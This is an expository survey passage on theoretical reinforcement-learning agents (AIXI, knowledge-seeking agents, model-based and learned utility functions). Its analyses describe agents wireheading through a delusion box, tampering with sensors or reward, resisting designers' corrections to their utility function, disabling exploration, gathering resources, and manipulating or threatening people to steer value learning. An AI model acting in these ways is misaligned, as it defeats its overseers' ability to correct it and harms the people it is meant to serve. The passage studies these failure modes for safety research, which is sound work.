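Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death. No algorithm can filter out programs that stop producing output, so AIXI has to include them. When one of these programs stops, it may only have failed as a predictor while the world continues. They say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the agent's chance of dying. Hutter is a co-author of both papers.

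On an alternative reading, the agent doesn't know what happens in the missing cases. It considers every way of spreading the missing probability over continued histories and values a policy by the worst result. This value is a Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the result is the same as for death. In the two-action example, however, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The risky policy has a missing weight of 2/3, and the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, which adds 2/3 to the policy's value. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value is higher than before, but under their definitions it is 4/3, so the agent now prefers the risky policy.

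| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with a reward of 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling so that the known outcomes add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

The worst-case reading also removes the incentive for suicide that comes from shifting rewards. Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the value of the worst continuation too, so all policies lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. But if the missing probability means death, an agent that treats it as ignorance will take a 50% risk of dying at every step.

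Wyeth and Hutter find that the worst-case value has a computational advantage, since an algorithm can approximate it from below under conditions where this may not be possible for the value under the death interpretation. They concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to rescale the probabilities instead. In their example, the standard rescaling would make the agent even more reckless because it excludes the possibility of death.

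## Knowledge-seeking agents

Ring and Orseau's fourth agent, which avoids constant use of the delusion box, grew out of a different objection to AIXI. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) argued that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because it depends on a teacher to define its rewards. He proposed an agent that needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world. He placed it halfway between Solomonoff's theory, which predicts but doesn't act, and AIXI.

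### Ruling out programs

The agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$, the negative of the total prior weight of the programs consistent with the history, so utility rises whenever an observation contradicts one of them. Only the utility $m$ steps ahead counts, so the agent will accept a series of uninformative observations to reach a place where it can learn more.

Suppose that the agent looks one step ahead, that four programs remain, and that it can press one of three buttons. Each program predicts what the agent will see:

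| Program | Weight | Red button | Blue button | Green button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1/8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The weights add up to 1, so the probability of each result equals the weight that would remain after it. The expected remaining weight is therefore a sum of squares. For red it is $(1/2)^2+(1/2)^2=0.5$, and for blue it is $(3/4)^2+(1/8)^2+(1/8)^2\approx0.59$. Green removes no weight, so its value is 1. The agent presses red because it has the lowest expected remaining weight.

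The agent minimizes the weight of the remaining programs, not their number. Blue would exclude 2.25 programs on average and red only 2, but red is the better test of A, which has half the weight.

Aslanides calls this version the Square agent, after the squares in the sum. A second version, the Shannon agent, has the utility $-\log\rho(h)$, which gives more credit for rare results. Red is worth 1 bit and blue about 1.06, so the Shannon agent presses blue. Both versions seek observations they can't predict, the opposite of what the prediction-seeking agent does.

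### Why the box has nothing to teach

In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that knowledge is harder to fake than rewards. The agent can't add new knowledge to its own input, because it already knows what it would add. If it programs the box to replace its input with zeros, every program that contains a working box predicts zeros, whatever the world behind the box is like, so seeing zeros rules out none of these programs.

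In the earlier example, the environments with a box have total weight 1/16 and the true environment has weight $2^{-1000}$. An agent that feeds itself zeros forever can never get $\rho(h)$ below 1/16. An agent that watches the inner world instead can bring $\rho(h)$ down towards $2^{-1000}$, so a knowledge-seeking agent has a reason not to tamper with its input.

A knowledge-seeking agent may still use the box occasionally. If it doesn't know whether the box exists, it can find out by asking for zeros and checking whether they arrive. It also loses no information by running a program that only rearranges what it sees.

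Ring and Orseau formally claim only that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use" the box. This agent already knows the true environment, but it still scores histories by the ignorant prior $\rho$, because otherwise it would have nothing left to learn. For the agent that has to learn its environment, they say only that they expect similar behavior.

According to the paper's abstract, the knowledge-seeking agent behaves "completely as expected", and according to its conclusion, the agent "will not deceive itself by using the delusion box". The argument doesn't establish either claim for a learning agent, which chooses experiments based on what its prior predicts and could misjudge where the information is.

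### Noise that counts as knowledge

The 2011 agent treats anything unpredictable as informative. That works in a deterministic world, but Orseau concedes in the interview that in a noisy world the agent might watch television static forever.

Suppose a television shows one of 256 equally likely patterns at each step, and one of two equally likely rooms lies behind a door. Each look at the television divides $\rho(h)$ by 256, while opening the door divides it by 2, and only once. Opening the door takes a step that the agent could have spent watching the television, so the agent never opens it, however far ahead it plans.

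The agent isn't making a mistake by its own measure when it watches a noisy television. AIXI's mixture can represent the television as a huge number of deterministic programs, each with its own fixed sequence of patterns. Each new pattern rules out 255 of every 256 remaining programs, so the agent is learning which sequence it is watching, even though that sequence has no bearing on anything else.

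Orseau says that one could well consider this a form of self-delusion. It also shows that the argument about the box assumes the box runs a deterministic program. If the 2011 agent could connect the box to a hardware random-number generator, it would have an endless supply of utility and a good reason to cut itself off from the world.

A related fault involves the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe two equally likely environments and two actions. The first action returns a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other, but 90% of the time the interaction ends before the agent receives anything. The second action returns a 0 in both, and the interaction ends half the time. The agent can learn only from the first action, but without a correction for the missing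 probability, the Shannon agent values the first at about 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it chooses the second.

Leike and Hutter's remedy is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The first action is then worth one bit and the second nothing. But the rescaled agent ignores the chance that the interaction ends, as the reward maximizer did in Wyeth and Hutter's example. Here it picks the first action, which has a nine in ten chance of ending the interaction.

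### Counting only changes of belief

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the noise problem by changing the utility function. Their agent, KL-KSA, scores an observation by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Let $w_\nu$ be the agent's current probability for environment $\nu$, let $\nu(e)$ be the probability that $\nu$ gives to the next input $e$ after some action, and let $\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$ be the agent's overall prediction. The expected information gain of the action is

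$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the agent is named after it. An action scores well if the candidate environments' predictions of what will happen differ from the average prediction. To plan ahead, the agent replaces the single input $e$ with the whole sequence of inputs up to its horizon.

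The agent gets no value from flipping a coin it knows to be fair, even though nobody can predict how the coin will land. Every candidate environment gives heads a probability of 1/2, so $\xi$ does too. The ratio in the formula is therefore 1, and its logarithm is 0.

Now suppose that the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The agent's overall probability of heads is 3/4. The gain is

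$$\tfrac12\left[\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1/2}{3/4}+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1/2}{1/4}\right]+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1}{3/4}\approx0.31\text{ bits}$$

The first tails settles the question, so further flips are worth 0 bits. If the coin comes up heads ten times in a row, the next flip is worth only about 0.005 bits, so the agent will soon switch to a more informative action.

| Experiment | Unpredictability of the result | Expected information gain |
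|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 |
| Flip a coin that is either fair or two-headed | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Open a door to one of two equally likely rooms | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Watch a television with 256 random patterns | 8 bits | 0 |

The Shannon agent ranks these by the middle column and KL-KSA by the last one.

The repair works only if the agent's hypotheses include one in which the coin is fair. If they were all deterministic programs, each $\nu(e)$ would be 0 or 1, and the formula would reduce to the unpredictability in the middle column. KL-KSA would then watch the television as well. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by allowing stochastic hypotheses, so that randomness can be a known feature of a single environment.

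### What the agent eventually learns

AIXI learns to predict the results of its actions, but in general it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns both. Leike and Hutter report that in deterministic computable environments the value of the 2011 agent's policy, measured by the agent's own standard, converges to the best achievable, and that the same holds for KL-KSA.

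An agent can learn to predict correctly without identifying the one true program. Aslanides gives the example of a world in which emeralds are green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards. No experiment before Tuesday can rule out this world, and after Tuesday the same problem remains for worlds in which the change comes later.

Leike and Hutter also show that finite-horizon KL-KSA, like AIXI, is limit-computable if it is allowed to choose an action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best.

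Orseau and colleagues report toy experiments in which KL-KSA behaved as they expected. In the interview, while they were finishing the paper, Orseau thought that KL-KSA might also be less single-minded than its predecessor in a deterministic world, leaving a source of information for a while, exploring elsewhere and coming back later.

### Three agents in a maze

Aslanides's JavaScript program, AIXIjs, lets users directly compare the Square, Shannon and KL-KSA agents. The main trials, also reported in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), use a 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser that gives a reward 75% of the time. The agents plan six steps ahead using 600 sampled futures, and the results are averages over 50 runs. A knowledge-seeking agent's score is the share of the maze it has explored.

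In one trial, Aslanides added a tile to the maze that produces random observations. The Square and Shannon agents stayed at that tile and stopped exploring, but KL-KSA explored the maze normally.

The dispenser also acted as a noise source. In one set of runs, the agents knew the maze layout but not the dispenser's location, so they had nothing left to learn once they found it. The only remaining uncertainty was whether it would dispense a reward at each step, which was worth about 0.81 bits per step to a Shannon agent and nothing to KL-KSA. The Square and Shannon agents stayed at the dispenser, while KL-KSA moved at random and explored slightly more of the maze.

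The gap was much larger when the agents also had to learn the layout. In one run KL-KSA found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by cycle 440. It was still gaining information from revisiting tiles, because each visit slightly raised the probability it assigned to the tile being empty.

In the runs with a known layout, the Square and Shannon agents collected considerably more reward than the scaled-down AIXI, although reward was not part of their objective. Aslanides had no good hypothesis for this. The two agents were drawn to the dispenser, which explains how they earned reward at all, but not why AIXI earned less when it was trying to maximize reward.

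These trials are good evidence about the effects of noise, since they reproduce both the predicted failure and its repair in the same maze. They don't test knowledge-seeking agents with the box, since Aslanides's wireheading demonstration used only a reward maximizer. The worlds are also small, and the agents begin with hypotheses known to suit the maze. Aslanides and colleagues found that the choice of hypotheses strongly affected exploration for all three agents.

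### Exploration and traps

An agent that tries things in order to learn may try something it can't undo. Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau points out in the interview that an agent whose goal was to predict its future perfectly could jump into a trap where every observation is the same. KL-KSA assigns no value to doing this, because it would learn nothing more from a trap it already knows.

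A knowledge-seeking agent avoids a suspected trap while it has enough left to learn elsewhere. Suppose a chute is equally likely to lead to a sealed room where nothing ever changes or safely back to the start, and the rest of the world still holds 20 bits of information. Going down the chute yields one bit and a 50% chance of losing the other 20, for an expected total of 11 bits. Staying out yields 20, so the agent stays out. Once it has collected those 20 bits, staying out yields nothing and the chute still yields one bit, so the agent goes down the chute.

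Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent in which Lattimore combined KL-KSA with AIXI. BayesExp normally maximizes reward, but it switches to KL-KSA's policy for a while when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks towards zero over time. This fixes AIXI's tendency to explore too little. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment.

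Cohen, Catt and Hutter, in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that if an agent is certain to become optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1 it ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes, roughly, that the agent can never permanently secure the maximum reward in the true environment.

Two worlds are enough to show the core of the reasoning. They differ only in what happens when the agent jumps into a pit, which is fatal in the first world and yields a large permanent reward in the second. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in the second world must jump eventually. Until it jumps, its history is identical in both worlds, so it must jump in the first world too.

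Falling into a trap doesn't count against an agent under asymptotic optimality. Aslanides notes that once the agent is trapped, no policy does better than any other, so every policy is asymptotically optimal from then on. He concludes that the criterion should be taken with "a grain of salt".

In the online discussion of Cohen, Catt and Hutter's result, one commenter concluded that even weak optimality is too strong a requirement, since the agent "has to try everything once", and asked what weaker guarantee would still be useful. The reply was that there isn't really a good answer. Requiring good performance on average over a plausible range of environments leads back to maximizing expected utility, which may produce an agent that explores too little.

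### The proposal to build one

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence because its goal is hard to counterfeit. Orseau suspects that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial utility function with this property. A knowledge-seeking agent also avoids the usual conflict between exploring and using what it has learned, because its only task is to explore.

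But when Ring and Orseau say that the agent behaves as designed, they mean that it pursues its utility function in the real world instead of faking the result. Such an agent can still harm people, because neither $-\rho(h)$ nor the formula for information gain refers to them. It would choose an experiment that floods a valley and is worth three bits over a harmless one worth two.

Such an agent would also have reason to gather resources, since more energy, sensors and laboratories allow more experiments. And it would resist interference. Ring and Orseau observe that it must stop the environment from modifying its code if it is to keep choosing actions intelligently. It might not spare people, even if their complexity made them interesting to it. KL-KSA's interest in any one subject declines as it learns, and it could treat people badly while studying them.

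A designer has no way to ask a knowledge-seeking agent to do a task such as delivering a parcel, though Orseau counts its independence from a teacher as an advantage. Adding reward back, as BayesExp does, makes the agent useful but reintroduces the delusion box problem. BayesExp is also more likely than AIXI to find the box because it explores far more thoroughly, and it pursues reward whenever it isn't exploring.

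## Utility functions over the world instead of the input

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2012) looked for a solution to the delusion box problem that, unlike knowledge-seeking, would work for agents with a job to do. He starts with how he thinks about his own dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares about the dogs themselves, and goggles that showed him happy dogs wouldn't help them. He judges how they are doing from a mental model based on what he has seen and heard.

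### From history to model to utility

Hibbard's agent computes its utility in two steps. It first picks the program that best explains its history $h$:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$, given the agent's actions, and $\rho(q)$ is again higher for shorter programs. AIXI keeps every program that fits its history, but this agent keeps only the most probable one, which may include random events. Nobody knows an algorithm that always finds this program. Hibbard shows that the agent can still compute its utility if its models are finite and an approximate search is good enough.

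The agent then scores the model's internal states:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Each $z$ is one possible history of those states, such as where the dogs have been at every step. The agent can't observe $z$ directly, so it averages over the possibilities.

Utility is still a function of the history, as in Ring and Orseau's template. But their reward-maximizing and goal-seeking agents score only the observations, while Hibbard's agent also uses its record of its actions. If it has switched on a delusion box, that action is in the history, so the agent can use its model to discount what the box displays.

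The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model. Hibbard has them write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which the agent later matches to something in its model. Until then the agent follows a temporary utility function that makes it learn about its environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) suggests that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility could be used for this. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard therefore claims only that his method should work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what the agent will find.

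### A bet that the box can't help to win

In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a variable $s$ that is either true or false. Every fourth step a fair coin sets it anew, and it keeps that value until the next toss. The agent's action has three parts: a bet $a$ on the next value of $s$, a switch $b$ that turns the delusion box on or off, and a value $c$ for the box to display. The agent observes

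$$o_t=\begin{cases}c_t&\text{if the box is on}\\ s_t&\text{if the box is off}\end{cases}$$

Its utility is 1 when its last bet matches "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise. In the learned model, this specification matches $s$. If the agent has bet on true, its utility is therefore

$$u(h)=P(s_t=\text{true}\mid h)$$

Suppose the agent turns on the box and tells it to display true. It will see true whether $s$ is true or false, so the observation leaves this probability unchanged and doesn't make the agent's bet any more likely to be right.

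With the box off, the agent can bet correctly in three steps out of four and has to guess in the fourth, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, it has to guess at every step and averages 0.5. Hibbard gives both figures. If the designers had scored the bet against $o$ instead, the agent could bet on true, make the box display true and get a utility of 1 at every step.

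| The utility function compares the bet with | Box always off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The variable $s$ in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The observation $o$ | 0.875 | 1 |

The example doesn't rule out all use of the box. Once the agent has seen the result of a coin toss, it knows $s$ until the next toss, so it could run the box for three steps without making its estimates worse. In Hibbard's other example, the world has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern at every step, so running the box for even one step makes the agent's estimates slightly worse.

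More generally, the agent avoids the delusion box because it needs new information. Hibbard concedes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe, so it would have no reason to avoid the box, though it would still gain nothing from it. He argues that the real universe is random enough for observation to stay useful. He also says that his case against self-delusion rests on two examples and that he has no proof for a broad class of agents.

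The agent also has to learn to distinguish $s$ from $o$. In the example, it does this by turning the box on for a step or two, then off again, and seeing the old value return. An agent that had never tried the box would lack this evidence and might match the specification to the image instead of the variable behind it.

### Judging a plan by the present scorer

An agent could also corrupt whatever computes its score, without touching its sensors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, considers an AIXI whose programmers press a reward button when they like what it does. To keep AIXI from seizing the button, the programmers might replace it with a box inside the agent that works out which rewards people would want to give. The box could even punish attempts to modify it. But a capable agent whose goal is a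 high output from the box will still look for a way to control that output.

In Demski and Garrabrant's alternative, the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and evaluates that prediction with the box as it is now. Suppose a delivery robot's box outputs 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for an undelivered one. The robot can deliver the parcel, or it can leave the parcel in the van and rewrite the box to output 100. If it maximizes the box's future output, it rewrites the box, because 100 is more than 1. But the present box gives that plan 0, since the parcel stays in the van, so a robot that evaluates plans with the present box delivers the parcel.

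In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) called the second kind of agent an observation-utility maximizer and proposed a version that is uncertain about its utility function and learns it from evidence. Everitt and Hutter compare the two kinds of agent to the two sides of a philosophical debate that Robert Nozick began in 1974. He imagined a machine that gives its users the most pleasant delusions but leaves them useless to the real world. A reward maximizer would enter the machine, while an agent with a utility function over the world would refuse.

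### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Everitt and his co-authors Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter worked out when this argument holds. In their model of utility modification, each action contains an ordinary move and a choice of the utility function that the agent will have next. The agent can install any utility function at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real agent could do. The authors compare three ways of valuing the future:

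- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that any new utility function will change its later actions.

In their example, a chess agent sends its moves through a text interface, and a bug also lets it send a command that sets its utility function to 1 for every situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good play earns 0.6 per step by the original utility function. After the change, the agent doesn't care which moves it makes and earns only 0.1 per step by the original function. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the weights add up to 10.

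| Agent | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of changing it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function because the new function will determine its score. If the new function gives a utility of 1 at every step, the agent gets the highest total that any policy could reach, so this rewrite is always optimal. Afterward, the agent may care only about staying in operation and keeping anyone from changing its utility function back, or it may not care whether people switch it off. Everitt and his co-authors leave open when each outcome occurs.

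The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it expects to keep playing good chess afterward. It might rewrite its goal or damage its own circuits without foreseeing the effect on its behavior.

The realistic agent keeps its utility function. If it changed the function, it could still make a good move worth 0.6 in that step, but it expects the bad play afterward to add only 0.9. Everitt and his co-authors prove that an optimal realistic agent will make only modifications that leave its actual behavior optimal by its original utility function. It may speed up its own code, for example. Hibbard had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement won't modify itself at all. Everitt and his co-authors note that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, so it depends on how the agent breaks ties. Their own proof doesn't need the strict-improvement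 condition.

The proof assumes the agent already knows which actions will modify it and how. The paper leaves open how an agent would learn this. Everitt and colleagues later applied the same idea to trained reward functions, calling it current-reward-function optimization.

The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to the information it receives. The chess agent's original utility is its latest reward. A realistic agent won't change that function to a constant, but it may reprogram the chessboard to report a win, as the paper notes in a footnote. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has the same weakness, since its fixed utility function depends only on observations.

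Demski and Garrabrant's claim that wireheading "vanishes" once designers switch to observation-utility agents is true only if the scorer receives a prediction about the world instead of one about the agent's input. Hibbard's proposal supplies such a prediction, but a hedonistic agent could still replace its utility function about the world with a constant. Preventing wireheading therefore requires both a utility function about the world and an agent that is realistic about changing that function.

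### Writing a goal in the agent's own terms

The designer of a reinforcement-learning agent only has to provide rewards, but the designer of a utility agent must, as Everitt and Hutter point out, write a function of the agent's internal representation of the world. If that representation is a neural network, the designer may not know which part of it represents the chessboard, let alone a vague goal such as making people happy. Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can match his specifications to the learned model, and leaves the details to research on recognizing people and objects. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* takes up his and Dewey's idea and assumes that advanced AI will have a utility function over states of affairs, which leaves open how to write one.

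Matching a specification fairly well may not be good enough. Demski and Garrabrant warn that recognizing humans with merely decent statistical accuracy could lead an agent back to wireheading. Suppose a robot's goal is to have many healthy people in a building, and its recognizer counts some wax figures as healthy people. The robot could then satisfy the goal by filling the building with wax figures, without touching its sensors or its utility function.

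The model may also be wrong. Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. This is a fair answer for errors that occur at random, but an agent chooses the plan its model rates highest, which favors plans the model overrates. If the model correctly rates 999 plans at 0.5 and wrongly rates one worthless plan at 0.9, the agent will choose the worthless plan. Demski and Garrabrant argue that, for optimization in general, the harder an agent searches for a high score, the more likely it is to choose an option whose score no longer reflects what the designers wanted.

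### Utility functions that favor delusion

Even with a perfect model, a utility function over the world may reward delusion, because the agent's sensor is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter give the example

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s)=d_s(u'(s))$$

where $u'$ scores the state and $d_s$ is whatever the sensor does to that score. A chess agent with this utility function would value rewiring its sensor and losing the game at 1 instead of −1, because a state with a rewired sensor is exactly what the function favors.

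To exclude such cases, Everitt and Hutter split the state into the sensor's distortion and everything else, which they call the inner state $\check s$. If utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action is

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{\check s}B(\check s\mid a)\,u(\check s)$$

The distortion no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by rewiring its sensor. If the distortion can change utility, but by at most $\varepsilon$, the agent would sacrifice at most $\varepsilon$ of real utility to delude itself. Hibbard told them that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, though they think a similar argument applies to both.

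But a designer who can't read the agent's representation can't easily tell which part of it describes the sensor. Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest a utility function that applies the same small scoring rule to every short stretch of the representation and adds up the results. Tampering with the sensor would then affect only a few terms of the sum. This works if the representation is laid out somewhat like the real world, the sensor takes up little of it, and the designers care roughly equally about all parts of the world. The last condition isn't met for a chess agent, whose designers care mostly about one board.

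An agent that learns its utility function from rewards can't rule out $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ from experience, because that function agrees with every reward the agent receives, whether or not the sensor is working. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may have too little prior probability to matter.

### When the utility function needs an update

Hibbard wants the agent to recompute its utility function as its model improves, which conflicts with the agent's reason for protecting the function it has. Suppose an early model identifies John Smith's twin brother as "John Smith". A later update would make the agent look after John instead of the twin, which is a worse outcome by its present utility function. Hibbard acknowledges that the agent might therefore remove the updates from its own design, which would stop its utility function from becoming more accurate.

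Everitt and his co-authors find the same problem in their realistic agent. The agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function, and it will have an incentive to stop learning if learning changes that function. It may also turn off any random exploration its designers built in, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

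## Learning the utility function from evidence

If an agent learns its utility function from evidence, its designers don't have to specify the function correctly at the start. The agent may also accept corrections, since they are evidence about what the function is. Dewey called his version of such an agent a value learner. Its designers supply only a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them.

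### Averaging over the candidates

Let $h_{<k}$ be the history so far and $h$ a complete history up to the end of the agent's life. Dewey's agent takes the action with the highest value

$$V(a)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k}a)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

The first probability predicts how the history will continue. The second, $P(u\mid h)$, is the weight the agent gives to candidate $u$ after seeing all the evidence in $h$. The agent therefore scores each possible future with the weights it would hold at the end of that future, rather than its current weights.

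*Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong discussion, shows why this matters with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work, but it can check before it goes. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery has a utility of 1, and checking subtracts 0.1. Under the drone's present weights, going straight to either place has an expected utility of 0.5 and checking first has only 0.4, so checking looks like a waste. The expected utility of checking first rises to 0.9 if the drone instead uses the weights it will have after checking.

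The hedonistic agent also scored the future with its future values when it rewrote its utility function to a constant. Dewey's agent can't install a utility function of its own choosing, because the designers fix the rule $P(u\mid h)$ in advance. The inner sum depends only on the history, so it equals a single utility function $\bar u(h)=\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$. The value learner therefore fits Ring and Orseau's template for universal agents, and Wyeth and Hutter's existence proof for optimal policies covers it as long as $\bar u$ is continuous.

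An agent can raise $\bar u$ by doing well according to the candidate utility functions that the evidence favors, or by producing evidence that favors one that is easy to satisfy.

### Steering the evidence

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worked out when an agent would do this. In his example, which borrows from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, an agent is evenly split on whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can first ask its programmer, whose answer will settle which it should do.

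If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its divided values. The value of asking depends on how the agent scores the result and what answer it expects.

| Weights used for scoring | Expected answer | Asking | Not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | either, equally likely | 1 | 1.5 |
| Future | either, equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| Future | certainly "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

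Dewey's use of future weights fixes the problem in the first row but not the one in the third. The agent already knows what the programmer would say, but it stays evenly split until someone says it, so it doesn't ask and takes the easier option. If cakes were the easier option, it would have a strong incentive to ask, and would accept some loss of utility to do so.

Armstrong remarks in a footnote that Dewey's formula doesn't distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent. This makes the third case possible. The weights depend on what the history contains, so if a question is never asked, its answer can't affect them, even if the answer was predictable.

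*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) found the same behavior in a small gridworld. An agent can ask its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker's reward function gives 10 for becoming a banker, the doctor's gives 1 for becoming a doctor, and both subtract 0.1 for each step. When both parents would say "doctor", the trained agent asked neither and went straight to the banker's money. This scored 4.9 by its undecided values, but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, which scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 for going straight there as a banker. It already knew what she would say, but its reward function would change only once it heard her answer.

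Such an agent may even choose an action that is worse under every candidate utility function. If asking the mother carries an extra penalty of 1 whichever career is right, the agent still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking the father.

A parent in a gridworld gives fixed answers, but real people can be influenced. An agent could question them when they are tired, phrase its questions in its own favor, or threaten them. Demski and Garrabrant call this the human manipulation problem, and Everitt and colleagues treat it as feedback tampering. It also affects agents that learn from something other than rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, and apprenticeship learning can work by asking them what to do. Everitt and Hutter argue that both are vulnerable in their most straightforward forms, as is any scheme that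 learns from a signal the agent can influence.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Ordinary learning about facts doesn't have this problem. If someone gives a 50% chance to there being milk in the fridge, then deciding to look can't change that figure on average. They will end up at 0% or 100%, and must now regard the two as equally likely. Armstrong asked for the same property in values:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\text{ is correct})\mid a\big]=P(u\text{ is correct})\qquad\text{for every }u\text{ and every action }a$$

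He called this conservation of expected ethics. The agent may learn a great deal, but no action can shift its beliefs about the right utility function in a direction it can foresee. The agent in the third row of the table breaks this rule, because asking would certainly raise its probability for "cake" from 0.5 to 1. An agent that obeyed the rule would already value only cake, so it would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

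According to *Value learners and wireheading*, Dewey also held that his agent can't deliberately raise the probability of a candidate utility function as long as the distribution over candidates is well behaved. Conservation of expected ethics is one way to define "well behaved". The post points out that the risk returns when the updates come from people the agent can influence.

### Value reinforcement learning

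Everitt and Hutter turned the principle into a specific design in 2016, called value reinforcement learning. They kept the judge and sensor of their chess agent, which sees only the observed reward $r=d_s(\check r)$, not the inner reward $\check r=u^*(s)$. In the new design, the agent uses $r$ as evidence about $u^*$ instead of trying to maximize $r$.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, is the ordinary world model of a reinforcement learner: $B(s\mid a)$ predicts the state that an action leads to, and $B(r\mid s)$ predicts what the sensor will report there. The second, $C$, concerns the true utility function. It starts from a prior $C(u)$ over the candidates, and this implies a prediction of what an undistorted sensor would report:

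$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u:\,u(s)=r}C(u)$$

After seeing reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent drops every candidate with $u(s)\neq r$ and rescales the rest, which gives $C(u\mid s,r)$. The value of an action is the utility the agent expects, judged by these updated beliefs:

$$V(a)=\mathbb{E}_B\Big[\,\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)\;\Big|\;a\,\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_B$ averages over the states and rewards that $B$ predicts.

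Without further restrictions, this agent is a plain reward maximizer. Every candidate utility function that survives the update satisfies $u(s)=r$, so the inner sum is an average of numbers that all equal $r$, and the objective reduces to the expected observed reward, $\mathbb{E}_B[\,r\mid a\,]$. The agent treats reward as evidence about the utility function, but it believes whatever the sensor reports, so it gains exactly as much from a rigged sensor as an agent that values reward for its own sake.

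### The constraint and the theorem

The two sets of beliefs come apart when the agent tampers. An agent that has fixed its sensor at 1 can predict with certainty that the sensor will report 1, but it has no reason to think that most candidates would score the state at 1. Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency-preserving if, for every state $s$ that it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

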